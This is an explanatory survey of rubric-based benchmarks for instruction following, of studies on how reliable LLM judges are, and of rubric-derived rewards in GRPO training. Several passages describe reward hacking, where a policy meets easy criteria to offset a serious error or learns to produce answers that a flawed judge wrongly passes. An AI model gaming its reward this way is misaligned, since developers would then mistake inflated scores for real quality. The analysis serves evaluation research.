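1. Does the email give a total?
2. Is the total in pounds?
3. Is the total correct?

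The reply meets two of the three criteria, although its total is wrong and over budget. If the only criterion were "Does the email give the correct total of £2,940?", it would score zero, which is closer to how useful it is to the boss. Mehta and colleagues also recommend including the right answer in the criterion, which means the judge only has to compare two numbers. "Does the email handle the budget well?" would be too broad for a judge to mark reliably, and they tell writers to split criteria like that into parts.

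The rule matters most when training uses scores on individual criteria as a reward, because the model can score well on easy criteria without getting the answer right. But applying the rule takes judgment, since whoever writes the criteria has to decide what counts as meaningful.

The other rule is to put the user's intent above the literal wording. Surge AI gives the example of someone who wants to find file extensions and asks how to get the last three characters of each filename. For `photo.jpeg` the last three characters are "peg", and for `main.c` they are "n.c". A criterion that checks for the last three characters would therefore reward an answer that gets these extensions wrong and fail one that correctly splits the name at the final dot.

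In another example, from Mehta and colleagues, a user summarising an economics article in fluent Spanish asks for help improving their Spanish. A list of beginners' vocabulary could satisfy the request if it were taken literally. To avoid such literal readings, the experts read several models' replies before writing any criteria, and describe in their own words what the user wants and why. They then write the criteria to fit that description.

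The filename case is easy because the user explains the purpose. In many requests the purpose is less clear, and the person writing the criteria has to guess it. A reply that takes the request literally could then fail because the model guessed differently, which is hardly a failure to follow instructions.

### From 40% to 74% in six months

Mehta and colleagues report prompt-level scores for 18 models as of 3 June 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 40.4%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 38.7% and Gemini 3.5 Flash with 36.9%. Five models scored below 5%, and two of those scored 0%. GPT-5.4, one version behind GPT-5.5, scored 4.9%. Because a response must meet about 20 criteria at once, a modest improvement on each can produce a gap this large.

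The benchmark has only 75 prompts, so the ranking at the top is uncertain. A score near 40% has a margin of error of about 11 points, and the seven best models were within 7 points of one another.

Scores have since risen a lot. In late 2026, Gemini 4 Hydrogen led the ComplexConstraints leaderboard on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page with 73.7%. Three other versions of Gemini 4 scored between 70.3% and 72.9%, GPT-6 Astra scored 70.8%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 70.1%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.2% in a slightly earlier version of the rankings.

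The leaderboard does not define its score, so it could have switched from counting prompts passed to counting criteria met. That is unlikely, given a test by the software company Nanonets, whose *Complex Constraints* page reports that its own system met 90.0% of the criteria and passed 45.0% of the prompts. If the new leaderboard counted criteria, Gemini 4 would be well behind a system that was only slightly better than the best models of June. A smaller change, such as a looser pass threshold, is still possible. Surge AI's tax benchmark passes any reply that meets 95% of its rubric, and with 20 criteria a threshold like that would allow one miss.

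Nanonets was testing its own product, so its figures are weak evidence of the product's quality. They are more useful for showing how the two scores relate on such long rubrics. If misses were independent, the system would have met every criterion on only about 11% of prompts, rather than 45%. The misses were therefore clustered in some of the prompts, where the system missed about a fifth of the criteria on average.

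Part of the rise since June could also come from developers training on material similar to the benchmark's public prompts and criteria, as may have happened with IFEval. But every leading model has improved on many other tests over the same months, so there is no reason to think that such training accounts for most of the rise.

### Who writes the prompts and the criteria

He and colleagues compared the authorship of most of these benchmarks. With CFBench and ComplexConstraints added, the list looks like this:

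| Benchmark | Who wrote the prompts | Who wrote the criteria | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBench | People and models | Models | 1,852 |
| InFoBench | People | People | 500 |
| ComplexBench | People | People | about 1,150 |
| CFBench | Users and existing datasets, with revisions by annotators | Models, with revisions by annotators | 1,000 |
| WildIFEval | Users | Models | about 12,000 |
| MultiChallenge | People and models | People | 273 |
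| AdvancedIF | Experts | Experts | 1,645 |
| ComplexConstraints | Experts | Experts | 75 |

The labels are approximate. For instance, He and colleagues class ComplexBench's prompts as human-written, but Zhang and colleagues say its makers synthesised and refined data from earlier benchmarks.

Real users' requests are the best guide to what people want from a model, but only the user knows exactly what a request meant, and the user isn't available to write the criteria. WildIFEval's criteria are therefore a model's interpretation of a user's request. AdvancedIF avoids this problem because the person who wrote each request also wrote its criteria. However, its requests are somewhat artificial. Surge AI's experts wrote them with a clear focus on instruction following, and few people put six or more instructions into a message unless they need to.

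People who write the criteria for their own prompts can also overlook things. If they believe a prompt is clear, they will write criteria that assume it is. For ComplexConstraints, a second expert reviews each rubric, and a senior reviewer settles disagreements. AdvancedIF's rounds of review serve a similar purpose.

AdvancedIF and ComplexConstraints are less independent than they may look, because Surge AI supplied the experts for both and says that it helped Meta's team build AdvancedIF. Mehta and colleagues call AdvancedIF "independently developed" and say that its rubrics had different authors. That may be true of the individual writers, but the two groups could easily share habits, such as which kinds of constraint they think of first or how they phrase a criterion. Doing well on both benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence of a model's ability than doing well on two unrelated ones.

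### Requirements that nobody stated

AdvancedIF's experts derived their criteria from the instructions in the conversation, so a model that does everything the user asked should pass. The main exception is in the carried-context category, where a model sometimes has to recognise that an earlier detail is relevant. For example, if a user mentions a nut allergy earlier in the conversation, the model should account for it when the user later asks for a recipe without repeating it.

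ComplexConstraints goes further by testing requirements that the prompt leaves unstated. For example, a restaurant manager may ask for a schedule and mention that some employees observe religious dietary rules. Surge AI would expect the model not to assign those employees to prepare pork. This requires knowledge of which religions forbid pork and the inference that handling the meat could matter as well as eating it. The film crew prompt similarly requires knowledge of the union's rest rules.

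There is a good case for counting such requirements, since someone who hires an assistant does not expect to spell out everything. A schedule that assigns a Muslim cook to pork is bad even if it follows every written instruction. But a low score can then have several causes. The model might have lost track of a stated rule, lacked professional knowledge, or made a reasonable assumption that the expert did not share. Only the first is a failure of instruction following in the ordinary sense. The second is closer to a gap in knowledge, and the third to a disagreement about what the user wanted.

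The prompt-level score makes this more serious, because a reply that meets 29 stated requirements can fail for missing one unstated requirement. The main table in Mehta and colleagues' paper gives only one score for each model. Separate scores for explicit and implicit criteria would help a great deal, and the experts have already labelled the criteria this way.

### Selecting prompts that models fail

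He and colleagues kept only prompts that had made a model fail, which makes a benchmark harder and keeps it useful for longer. GPT-5 averaged 77.9%, but it would probably do better on unselected requests of the same kind, since the selection removed the ones that a model could already handle. Its 22% shortfall therefore should not be read as its failure rate on ordinary requests with several instructions.

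Comparisons between models can suffer too. Imagine two equally good models that each fail 20 of the same 100 prompts, with 8 failures in common. If the benchmark's makers keep only the 20 prompts that the first model failed, then on those prompts:

- the first model has passed none
- the second has passed 12, or 60%

The first model would do somewhat better on a second attempt, because its replies vary between runs, but it would still look worse than an equally capable model. Models trained in a similar way are likely to share its weaknesses and also look worse than they are. He et al. do not name the model they used for the selection, so readers can't tell which models in the results the selection disadvantaged.

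Keeping only the prompts that a model fails also raises the share of faulty prompts. If a model really fails 20 of 100 prompts, and annotators wrongly record 4 more failures because of ambiguous instructions, the faulty prompts make up 4% of the original set but 17% of the 24 that are kept. Careful review can remove many of them, and AdvancedIF's criteria went through several rounds of it.

ComplexConstraints used a gentler method. Its experts tried their prompts on a leading model and adjusted the difficulty, aiming for tasks that models sometimes get right, because these are the most useful for training. Mehta and colleagues say that the difficulty "is not artificially engineered" and comes from the realism of the work. This seems inconsistent with their own account of tuning it task by task. The prompts may well be realistic, but the June 2026 figure of 40.4% still depended partly on how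 hard the experts chose to make them.

This matters little to a developer checking whether a new version of a model is better than the last one, provided neither version was used in the selection. It matters more to a business deciding whether it can trust a model with its schedules. The business would learn more by testing the model on a sample of its own requests, including the easy ones.

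## Studies of whether judges and criteria are right

The hikes reply could get the wrong score for two reasons. A judge model might misread it, for instance by deciding that eight correctly sorted trails are out of order. Or the rubric might include a vague criterion, require something the user never wanted, or lack a criterion it needs. Several studies from 2026 separate these errors by holding one part fixed. Some give judges sound criteria and compare their verdicts with careful labels, while others keep the same judge and change the rubric.

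### How small errors add up

Suppose a judge wrongly fails 5% of the criteria that a reply has met, and its errors are independent. A perfect reply to a prompt with 20 criteria then has a 0.95²⁰, or 36%, chance of passing all of them. These errors lower the prompt-level score far more than the criterion-level score, which still averages 95%. Allowing one failed criterion would raise the pass rate to 74%.

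Judges also mark missed criteria as met. If this judge did so 30% of the time, a reply that missed one criterion and met the other 19 would pass 11% of the time (0.95¹⁹ × 0.3).

The result changes if a judge's errors are correlated. Suppose a judge misreads one reply in ten, wrongly fails half of that reply's criteria, and marks all other replies correctly. It still wrongly fails 5% of met criteria, but a perfect reply now passes about 90% of the time. A judge's accuracy on single verdicts alone therefore doesn't determine how far it distorts a prompt-level score.

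In training, it also matters whether the judge repeats a mistake across replies to the same prompt. For example, the judge might wrongly fail all eight replies in a GRPO group on time format. If each criterion earns part of the reward, all eight lose the same amount and the comparison between them is unaffected. But if only a perfect reply earns a reward, all eight get zero.

In studies, model judges often disagree with human graders well over 5% of the time. In *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash marked students' chemistry answers against yes-or-no criteria. It matched the human verdict 78.0% of the time, or 80.7% after seeing five graded examples. In some of the mismatches, the model will have wrongly passed an answer or the human grader will have made a mistake.

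Judges must be more reliable than this on some benchmarks. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 73.7% on ComplexConstraints, where prompts have about 21 criteria each. If a reply counts only when it meets every criterion, and the judge's errors are independent, the judge can have wrongly failed at most about 1.5% of met criteria.

### RubricEval: single verdicts

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, tested judges on 3,486 items, each with an instruction, a reply and one criterion. The criteria came from six benchmarks, including CFBench and AdvancedIF, and people had written or checked all of them. The replies came from nine open models. Labelling every verdict by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers used other judges:

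1. Four models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) marked each reply against its whole rubric. The researchers dropped every criterion on which all four agreed.
2. The same four judged each disputed criterion again, separately and with reasons. If they now agreed, their verdict became the label. These 2,034 items form the Easy set.
3. For the remaining criteria, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the four models' reasons. If these two agreed, their verdict became the label, which produced the 1,452 items of the Hard set. The researchers dropped the others.

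Two people then labelled a sample of 160 items and agreed with the existing labels on 85.0% of them. The table gives each judge's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on missed criteria. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.2 | – |
| GPT-4o | 84.4 | 56.0 |
| o3-mini | 87.2 | 70.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6 | 75.9 |
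| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 72.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 83.0 |
| o3 | – | 84.8 |

GPT-4o, which CFBench uses as its judge, did little better than guessing on RubricEval's Hard set, and o3-mini, AdvancedIF's judge, was wrong on about three items in ten. RubricEval leaves out all criteria on which four models agreed, so these are not the judges' error rates on CFBench and AdvancedIF.

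The ranking on the Hard set is also less fair than it looks. o3, which came first, had helped to write the labels, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came last, was one of the four models whose disagreements define the set. When four judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, between one and three of them are right, so their average accuracy on such items must be between 25% and 75%, however good they are. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had no part in the labelling, which makes their scores easier to trust. Gemini 3 Pro's 83.0% is close to the rate at which people agreed with the labels, so the benchmark has little room to show that another judge is better.

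Accuracy also depends on the kind of criterion. Across both sets, four judges scored as follows, in percent:

| What the criterion checks | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of items | 80.0 | 94.7 | 61.3 | 89.3 |
| Numerical limits | 78.6 | 86.6 | 68.7 | 88.6 |
| Format | 75.9 | 86.1 | 66.8 | 84.9 |
| Tone | 79.4 | 87.0 | 79.0 | 79.0 |
| Role or persona | 71.1 | 81.6 | 72.0 | 77.6 |
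| All criteria | 77.5 | 86.2 | 71.2 | 81.4 |

GPT-4o's weakness on order would affect criterion 4 of the hikes rubric, which requires the trails to be listed from shortest to longest. Pan and colleagues list format among the types that are hard for every judge, but o3-mini did better on format than on criteria overall. They also describe instructions with chains and conditions, like those in ComplexBench, as the hardest to judge, but that depends on the measure. By balanced accuracy, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash all did better at judging these than at judging any other type in the Hard set.

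### Judging criteria together or one at a time

A judge can mark a whole rubric in one pass or take each criterion separately, and it can give its verdict directly or reason first. Pan and colleagues tried all four combinations on a sample of their items and report balanced accuracy:

| Method | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric, no reasoning | 61.0 | 63.4 |
| Whole rubric, with reasoning | 69.9 | 70.4 |
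| One criterion at a time, no reasoning | 69.0 | 75.5 |
| One criterion at a time, with reasoning | 77.4 | 82.2 |

Each change added between 6 and 12 points. However, the researchers chose items in a way that favours separate judging. For every item, at least one of four models had made a mistake when marking the whole rubric, and the Easy labels are verdicts that the same models gave when judging separately with reasoning. GPT-4.1 was one of those models, so its score of 95.7% on Easy items with that method is unsurprising. On Hard items, separate judging with reasoning beat whole-rubric judging with reasoning by only 4 or 5 points. An improvement is plausible, but the full gap probably overstates its size on an ordinary benchmark.

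Later evidence suggests that judging criteria separately or together matters less for newer judges. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested three 2026 models both ways on human-labeled criteria and compared each with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities instead of text. Of 27 comparisons, 8 showed a significant difference in accuracy when the models judged criteria separately, and 7 when they read whole rubrics. Separate judging cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, a far smaller increase than the increase in requests.

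Changing the judge can change a score more than most training methods do. Pan and colleagues had three judges mark the same replies to CFBench prompts, checking all the criteria in one pass without reasoning. GPT-4o gave the replies a criterion-level score of 80%, and GPT-5.1 gave them 55%. When the judges marked each criterion separately and used reasoning, their scores still ranged from 62% to 74%. Scores on the same benchmark should therefore not be compared between papers that use different judges.

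### IF-RewardBench: ranking several replies

GRPO compares several replies to the same prompt, and a judge that is accurate on single criteria can still rank similar replies in the wrong order. In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested how well judges rank replies, using 842 instructions and 6,011 replies. For each instruction, they sampled eight replies from a single model, as GRPO does, so that differences in style between models would not affect the ranking. Scripts checked some of the constraints. Two annotators judged each reply on all the others, and a third person made spot checks.

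The researchers count one reply as better than another only if it meets every criterion the other meets and at least one more. For example, a reply about hikes that meets six criteria ranks above one that meets five only if the six include all five. Otherwise, the benchmark doesn't rank the pair, because the order would depend on which criteria matter more. Annotators then removed doubtful pairs and kept 71.2%. Training has no such filter, so its rewards also depend on judges' verdicts on pairs that people could not rank.

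Kendall's correlation measures how closely a judge's ranking matches the human one, where 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation and −1 is the reverse order. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.61, GPT-5.1 0.53, DeepSeek-V3.2 0.40 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.09. A separate group of human annotators scored 0.76. Without ties, 0.61 would mean ordering about 80% of pairs correctly, and 0.76 about 88%.

The judges' main weakness was noticing missed criteria. Wen and colleagues report an F1 score, which combines the share of cases a judge finds with the share of its findings that are right. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.91 on met criteria and 0.68 on missed ones, while human annotators scored 0.92 and 0.74. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.84 and only 0.25. Because the replies met about three quarters of the criteria, a judge that always answered yes would score roughly 0.85 on met criteria. If a judge like Qwen2.5-72B supplied the rewards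 in training, it would seldom penalise a policy for missing a criterion.

Rubrics helped judges rank replies. When judges compared whole replies without one, Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 0.57 to 0.51 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 0.40 to 0.29. None of the dedicated reward models, which judge whole replies, scored above 0.14. Most were built to assess general quality, much of which this test deliberately holds constant, so the result doesn't show that they are poor at their usual task.

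In both IF-RewardBench and RubricEval, judges do better with reasoning. GLM-4.6's correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.28 when reasoning was switched off. The results for format differ. Format is among the easier categories to judge in IF-RewardBench, where style and social situation are among the hardest, but it is harder in RubricEval. This could be because RubricEval leaves out criteria on which four judges agree. If they agree on most format criteria, only the difficult ones remain in the test.

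Wen and colleagues also found that judges were worse at ranking replies from stronger models, probably because those replies have fewer and subtler faults. A judge that was good enough for 2024 models may therefore be too weak for 2026 models.

### Mistakes that judges share

Averaging several verdicts can reduce judge error. In IF-RewardBench, using five verdicts from GLM-4.6 raised its correlation from 0.42 to 0.48, but more verdicts did not raise it further. Adding other judges helps only if they make different mistakes.

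They often don't. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, a task for which each item had labels from 100 people. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is approximately

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here φ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. Their majority verdict was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for independent judges of the same quality.

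Judges also tend to share errors when they grade with rubrics. Rao and Callison-Burch took the 84 wrong verdicts in which Jev was most confident, across seven datasets, and gave the same cases to three language models. The models matched Jev's answer in 96% of their verdicts, about twice the rate expected if their errors were independent. However, most of these criteria ask for a level on a scale rather than a yes or no. Human raters had also disagreed on 62 of the 72 cases that had more than one rater, so many of the shared verdicts counted as wrong may be defensible.

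RubricEval takes its labels from agreement between models, so mistakes the models share can end up in the labels. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. RubricEval drops the criteria on which its four judges agree in the first stage, so it cannot detect mistakes they share there. If they agree on a wrong answer in the second stage, the benchmark penalizes any tested judge that answers correctly.

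### RubricBench: who writes the criteria

Everything so far takes the criteria as given. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, instead varied the rubric and kept the judge the same. They selected 1,147 pairs of replies from existing datasets in which people had marked the better reply. Annotators wrote 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria for each instruction, without seeing the replies, so that they could not tailor the criteria to the preferred one. (The experts behind ComplexConstraints did the opposite and read several replies first.) Each judge then chose the better reply with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with the human rubric. The scores are the percentage of correct choices:

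| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Seven judges were more accurate with human rubrics than with their own, by 22 to 28 percentage points and by about 27 for most of them. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose wrongly on 42% of pairs with its own rubrics and on 15% with human ones. Roughly 27 points of its error therefore came from worse criteria, and the other 15 came from misapplied criteria and from pairs on which people themselves might disagree.

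In one case where the judge misapplied its criteria, the user needed complete code to replace an existing function. The judge noted that one reply didn't provide it, but chose that reply because its explanation was better.

In one example of a bad model-written rubric, a user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human-written criteria required the reply to ask for the rate. The model-written criteria checked the arithmetic under whatever rate the reply used, so a reply that assumed 3% passed and one that asked for the rate failed. Some users might prefer an estimate with a stated assumption, but the model-written criteria didn't address whether the reply should estimate or ask.

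Five automatic methods for writing criteria reproduced between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria they wrote matched no human one. Writing more criteria did not help GPT-4o mini, whose accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%, when it drew on 32 sampled rubrics instead of 4. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two of the human criteria per prompt, compared with 58.0% with a full rubric of its own.

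The gap is probably smaller on ordinary prompts. Zhang and colleagues chose pairs that mislead judges, such as those where the worse reply is longer or better formatted, which is why some judges scored below 50%. They also checked the human rubrics against other replies to make sure the criteria could be used to distinguish good replies from bad ones. The model-written rubrics were not revised in this way.

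Newer models have narrowed the gap between their rubrics and human ones, but have not closed it. In *From Cases to Criteria*, Deng, Huang and Zhao (2026) repeated the comparison in November on 230 of the pairs, with a newer judge. Accuracy was 75.1% with human rubrics, 47.1% with rubrics that Qwen3.7-flash wrote from the prompt alone, and 54.9% with those of its successor, Qwen3.8-flash.

Experts also make mistakes when they write rubrics. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists nine faults, including subjective wording, missing or redundant criteria, excessive rigidity and criteria that a model can satisfy without doing the task. In 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics, the less essential criteria tended to carry more weight, so a reply could fail on what mattered most and still score well. But GPT-5.5, playing five expert roles,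 judged which criteria were essential. Given RubricBench's results, a model's judgment of which criteria matter is weak evidence that a human expert's judgment is wrong.

### Moving rubrics and judges to another field

A developer who has good general rubrics might hope to use them to write rubrics for medicine. Deng and colleagues tested this with a method that sorts old criteria by what they check, such as staying within a budget, and adapts the relevant ones to a new prompt. They used it to write rubrics for HealthBench, first with examples from RubricBench and then with examples from HealthBench itself. The table compares each result with rubrics written from the prompt alone in the same experiment:

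| Source of the examples | Match with physicians' criteria (F1) | Correct choice of the better reply |
|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 19.0 → 20.4 | 41.4% → 47.9% |
| HealthBench | 18.8 → 25.6 | 40.0% → 52.0% |

General examples brought the criteria hardly any closer to the physicians'. They helped more with choosing between replies, improving it about half as much as medical examples did, perhaps because some HealthBench replies differ in ways that general criteria can capture. Showing the model similar RubricBench cases without sorting their criteria made the match slightly worse than using no examples.

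Checking whether replies meet criteria seems to transfer between fields better than writing criteria does. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a judge that needs little compute by training a simple classifier on the internal states of Qwen3-1.7B. After training on science criteria, it scored 0.72 on medical ones (the average of F1 for met and missed criteria), compared with 0.78 for a judge trained on medicine. In the other direction, a medical judge scored 0.70 on science, compared with 0.75 for the science judge. But the science judge's total scores for whole medical replies were closer to the reference scores than the medical judge's were, presumably because more of its errors cancelled out.

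It makes sense that checking would transfer more easily, because someone without medical training can often see whether a reply tells the user to call an ambulance but may not know that it should. However, the reference verdicts in this test came from GPT-4o, so the scores measure how well a small judge imitates GPT-4o in a new field, including any mistakes GPT-4o makes in reading medical criteria.

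### Human disagreement and training pressure

Human labels are a better standard, but people also disagree. The annotators for IF-RewardBench had a Cohen's kappa of 0.67 in their first round, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa rose to 0.87 after the researchers removed doubtful cases, which left a cleaner set of verdicts than a benchmark or training run would normally have.

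When a judge and the graders disagree about the chemistry answers, it is hard to tell which is wrong. Gemini 3 Flash matched the graders on about 78% of verdicts in early 2026, and in September three newer judges scored between 76% and 79% on a sample from the same dataset. A much older and smaller model, which an earlier team had trained on the graders' verdicts, reached 86.8%. The newer judges are probably better at chemistry than that model, so its higher score must come partly from learning the graders' habits, such as how much imprecision to forgive. Training a judge on human verdicts, as He and colleagues did for RIFL, can teach it such habits, but it will also learn the graders' mistakes.

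A more accurate judge isn't always a better source of rewards either. Xie and colleagues trained the same policy with judges of different sizes and had GPT-4o score the results:

| Size of the judge | Accuracy on fixed replies (F1) | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |

Training with each of the three judges raised the policy's score from 0.232, but the most accurate judge raised it least. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger judges gave many replies rewards near the limit of the scale, which left GRPO few differences to learn from. The experiment covers one policy and one set of science prompts, so the judges might rank differently with other policies or prompts.

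RubricEval, IF-RewardBench and RubricBench all use fixed replies from models that were not trained against the judge being tested. During training, the policy's replies change in response to the judge's verdicts, and the policy can learn to exploit errors that are rare in a fixed set. For example, a judge that wrongly passes one kind of vague answer loses little accuracy if only 1% of the test replies are of that kind. But if such answers earn full marks during training, the policy can learn to produce them until they make up most of the replies the judge grades.

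## Training methods: turning criteria into a reward

A benchmark can report a judge's verdicts one by one, but reinforcement learning needs a single number for each reply. Developers have to choose a formula that combines the verdicts, and their choice affects what the policy learns.

### From a prompt to an update

For the hikes request, one round of training has five steps:

1. The developer pairs the prompt with its rubric, here the seven criteria for the list of trails. Training needs thousands of prompts, so a language model usually writes the rubrics.
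2. The policy writes several replies to the prompt, often 8 or 16.
3. A judge model, or code where possible, marks every reply against every criterion.
4. A formula turns the verdicts on each reply into a reward.
5. The training algorithm compares the rewards and adjusts the policy.

The next round uses other prompts and the adjusted policy.

### Formulas for the reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use a weighted sum:

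reward = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the reply meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is. If all the weights are equal, the reward is the share of criteria met, often called a fractional reward. With a single criterion that code can check, the formula gives an ordinary program-checked reward.

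One of their medical prompts describes a 65-kilogram man whose blood is dangerously acidic, and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The full correction would be 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but correcting too fast is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150 mEq to begin with. In their experiments each criterion's weight depends on its category:

| Criterion, in short | Category | Weight |
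|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula for the dose | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps that lead to 780 mEq | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 |
| Notes that the figures indicate severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 |
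| Does not ignore the danger of correcting too fast | Pitfall | 0.9 |

The weights add up to 5.3. Suppose one reply meets every criterion except the second, because it recommends 400 mEq. Its reward is 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. Another reply gives the right dose but leaves out the patient's blood values and the remark about severity. It loses 0.7 + 0.3, so its reward is also 0.81, and training treats the two replies as equally good. A policy can therefore make up for a serious error by meeting easier criteria, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes as a form of reward hacking.

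One remedy is to count the weighted sum only when the reply meets the essential criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to 0 if a reply fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. The reply with the wrong dose would then score 0, and the other would still score 0.81.

Alternatively, Gunjal and colleagues have the judge combine the criteria. It reads the reply, the whole rubric and the categories, and gives one score from 1 to 10, which they rescale to between 0 and 1. Nobody has to choose numerical weights, and the judge can treat a dangerous dose as worse than two omissions. But a single score does not show which criteria the reply missed.

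The strictest formula multiplies the verdicts:

reward = Πⱼ cⱼ

This all-or-nothing reward is the prompt-level score of a single reply, just as the fractional reward is its criterion-level score.

### One GRPO update

Suppose the policy writes four replies to the hikes request, which meet 7, 6, 6 and 3 of the seven criteria. GRPO turns each reward r into an advantage, which measures how far it lies above or below the group's average:

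advantage = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The fractional rewards are 1, 0.86, 0.86 and 0.43. The replies meet 5.5 criteria on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, so the perfect reply gets (7 − 5.5)/1.5 = 1.0 and the worst gets (3 − 5.5)/1.5 = −1.67. The all-or-nothing rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The table also includes a hybrid reward, which is the average of the other two.

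| Criteria met | Advantage, fractional | Advantage, all-or-nothing | Advantage, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.0 | 1.73 | 1.65 |
| 6 | 0.33 | −0.58 | −0.31 |
| 6 | 0.33 | −0.58 | −0.31 |
| 3 | −1.67 | −0.58 | −1.04 |

Training makes a reply more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. With the fractional reward, the policy mostly learns to avoid replies like the worst one. The two near misses also become a little more likely, although both would fail the prompt. With the all-or-nothing reward, the policy learns to imitate the perfect reply, and training discourages a reply with one mistake as strongly as a reply with four. The hybrid reward also discourages the near misses, but much less than the worst reply.

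If every reply had met one criterion fewer, the fractional advantages would be the same, but the all-or-nothing rewards would all be 0 and provide no training signal. This is a serious problem for a weak policy. If it writes a perfect reply 5% of the time, about two thirds of its groups of eight contain none, compared with fewer than one in 200 for a policy that succeeds half the time. A group of only perfect replies also provides no signal, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) points out, because those rewards are identical too.

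Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. Suppose all four replies meet six criteria, but the judge wrongly fails the last reply on one of them. The fractional advantages are then 0.58 for the first three replies and −1.73 for the last, so one mistaken verdict has as much influence as a real difference would.

Some developers leave the division out, and *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) treats it as optional. Without it, the mistaken verdict would produce an advantage of only −0.11, but rare successes would also count for less. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that if one reply in eight succeeds, skipping the division makes the advantages almost three times smaller. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares GRPO with the variants Dr. GRPO, which skips the division, and DAPO, which leaves out groups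 whose rewards are all the same.

The update then applies a reply's advantage A to each of its tokens, the words and parts of words that the policy produces one at a time. Let ρ be a token's probability under the adjusted policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote the reply. For each token, GRPO maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" keeps ρ within the stated limits. If A is positive, raising the token's probability increases this quantity until ρ reaches 1 + ε, and after that it brings no further gain. With ε at 0.2, for example, one update has no reason to raise a token's probability by more than a fifth. Many methods also penalise the policy for moving too far from a reference model, usually the one that training started from.

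Every token in a reply gets the same advantage, so the update reinforces or discourages the good and bad parts together. If a near miss has the trails in the right order but lacks italics in the headers, a fractional reward in this group makes both the order and the faulty headers more likely, while an all-or-nothing reward makes both less likely. The policy learns which feature mattered only after many replies in which the order and the headers vary separately.

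### What Rubrics as Rewards found

Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, on about 20,000 science prompts. The model wrote 16 replies to each prompt, and GPT-4o mini judged them. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science rubrics, both with access to a reference answer. The rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average.

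The single score for the whole rubric worked best overall. It produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, over a policy trained with a judge that gave a score from 1 to 10 without a rubric. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

GPT-4o mini also graded the HealthBench replies, so part of that gain could come from learning to write replies that this judge scores highly. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but more convincing, because the benchmark's questions are multiple-choice with known answers.

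In a second experiment, the researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. The rubric rewards in this table all used the single score:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Judge's score without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's score after comparing the reply with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from the prompt alone | 32.0% |
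| Rubrics that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
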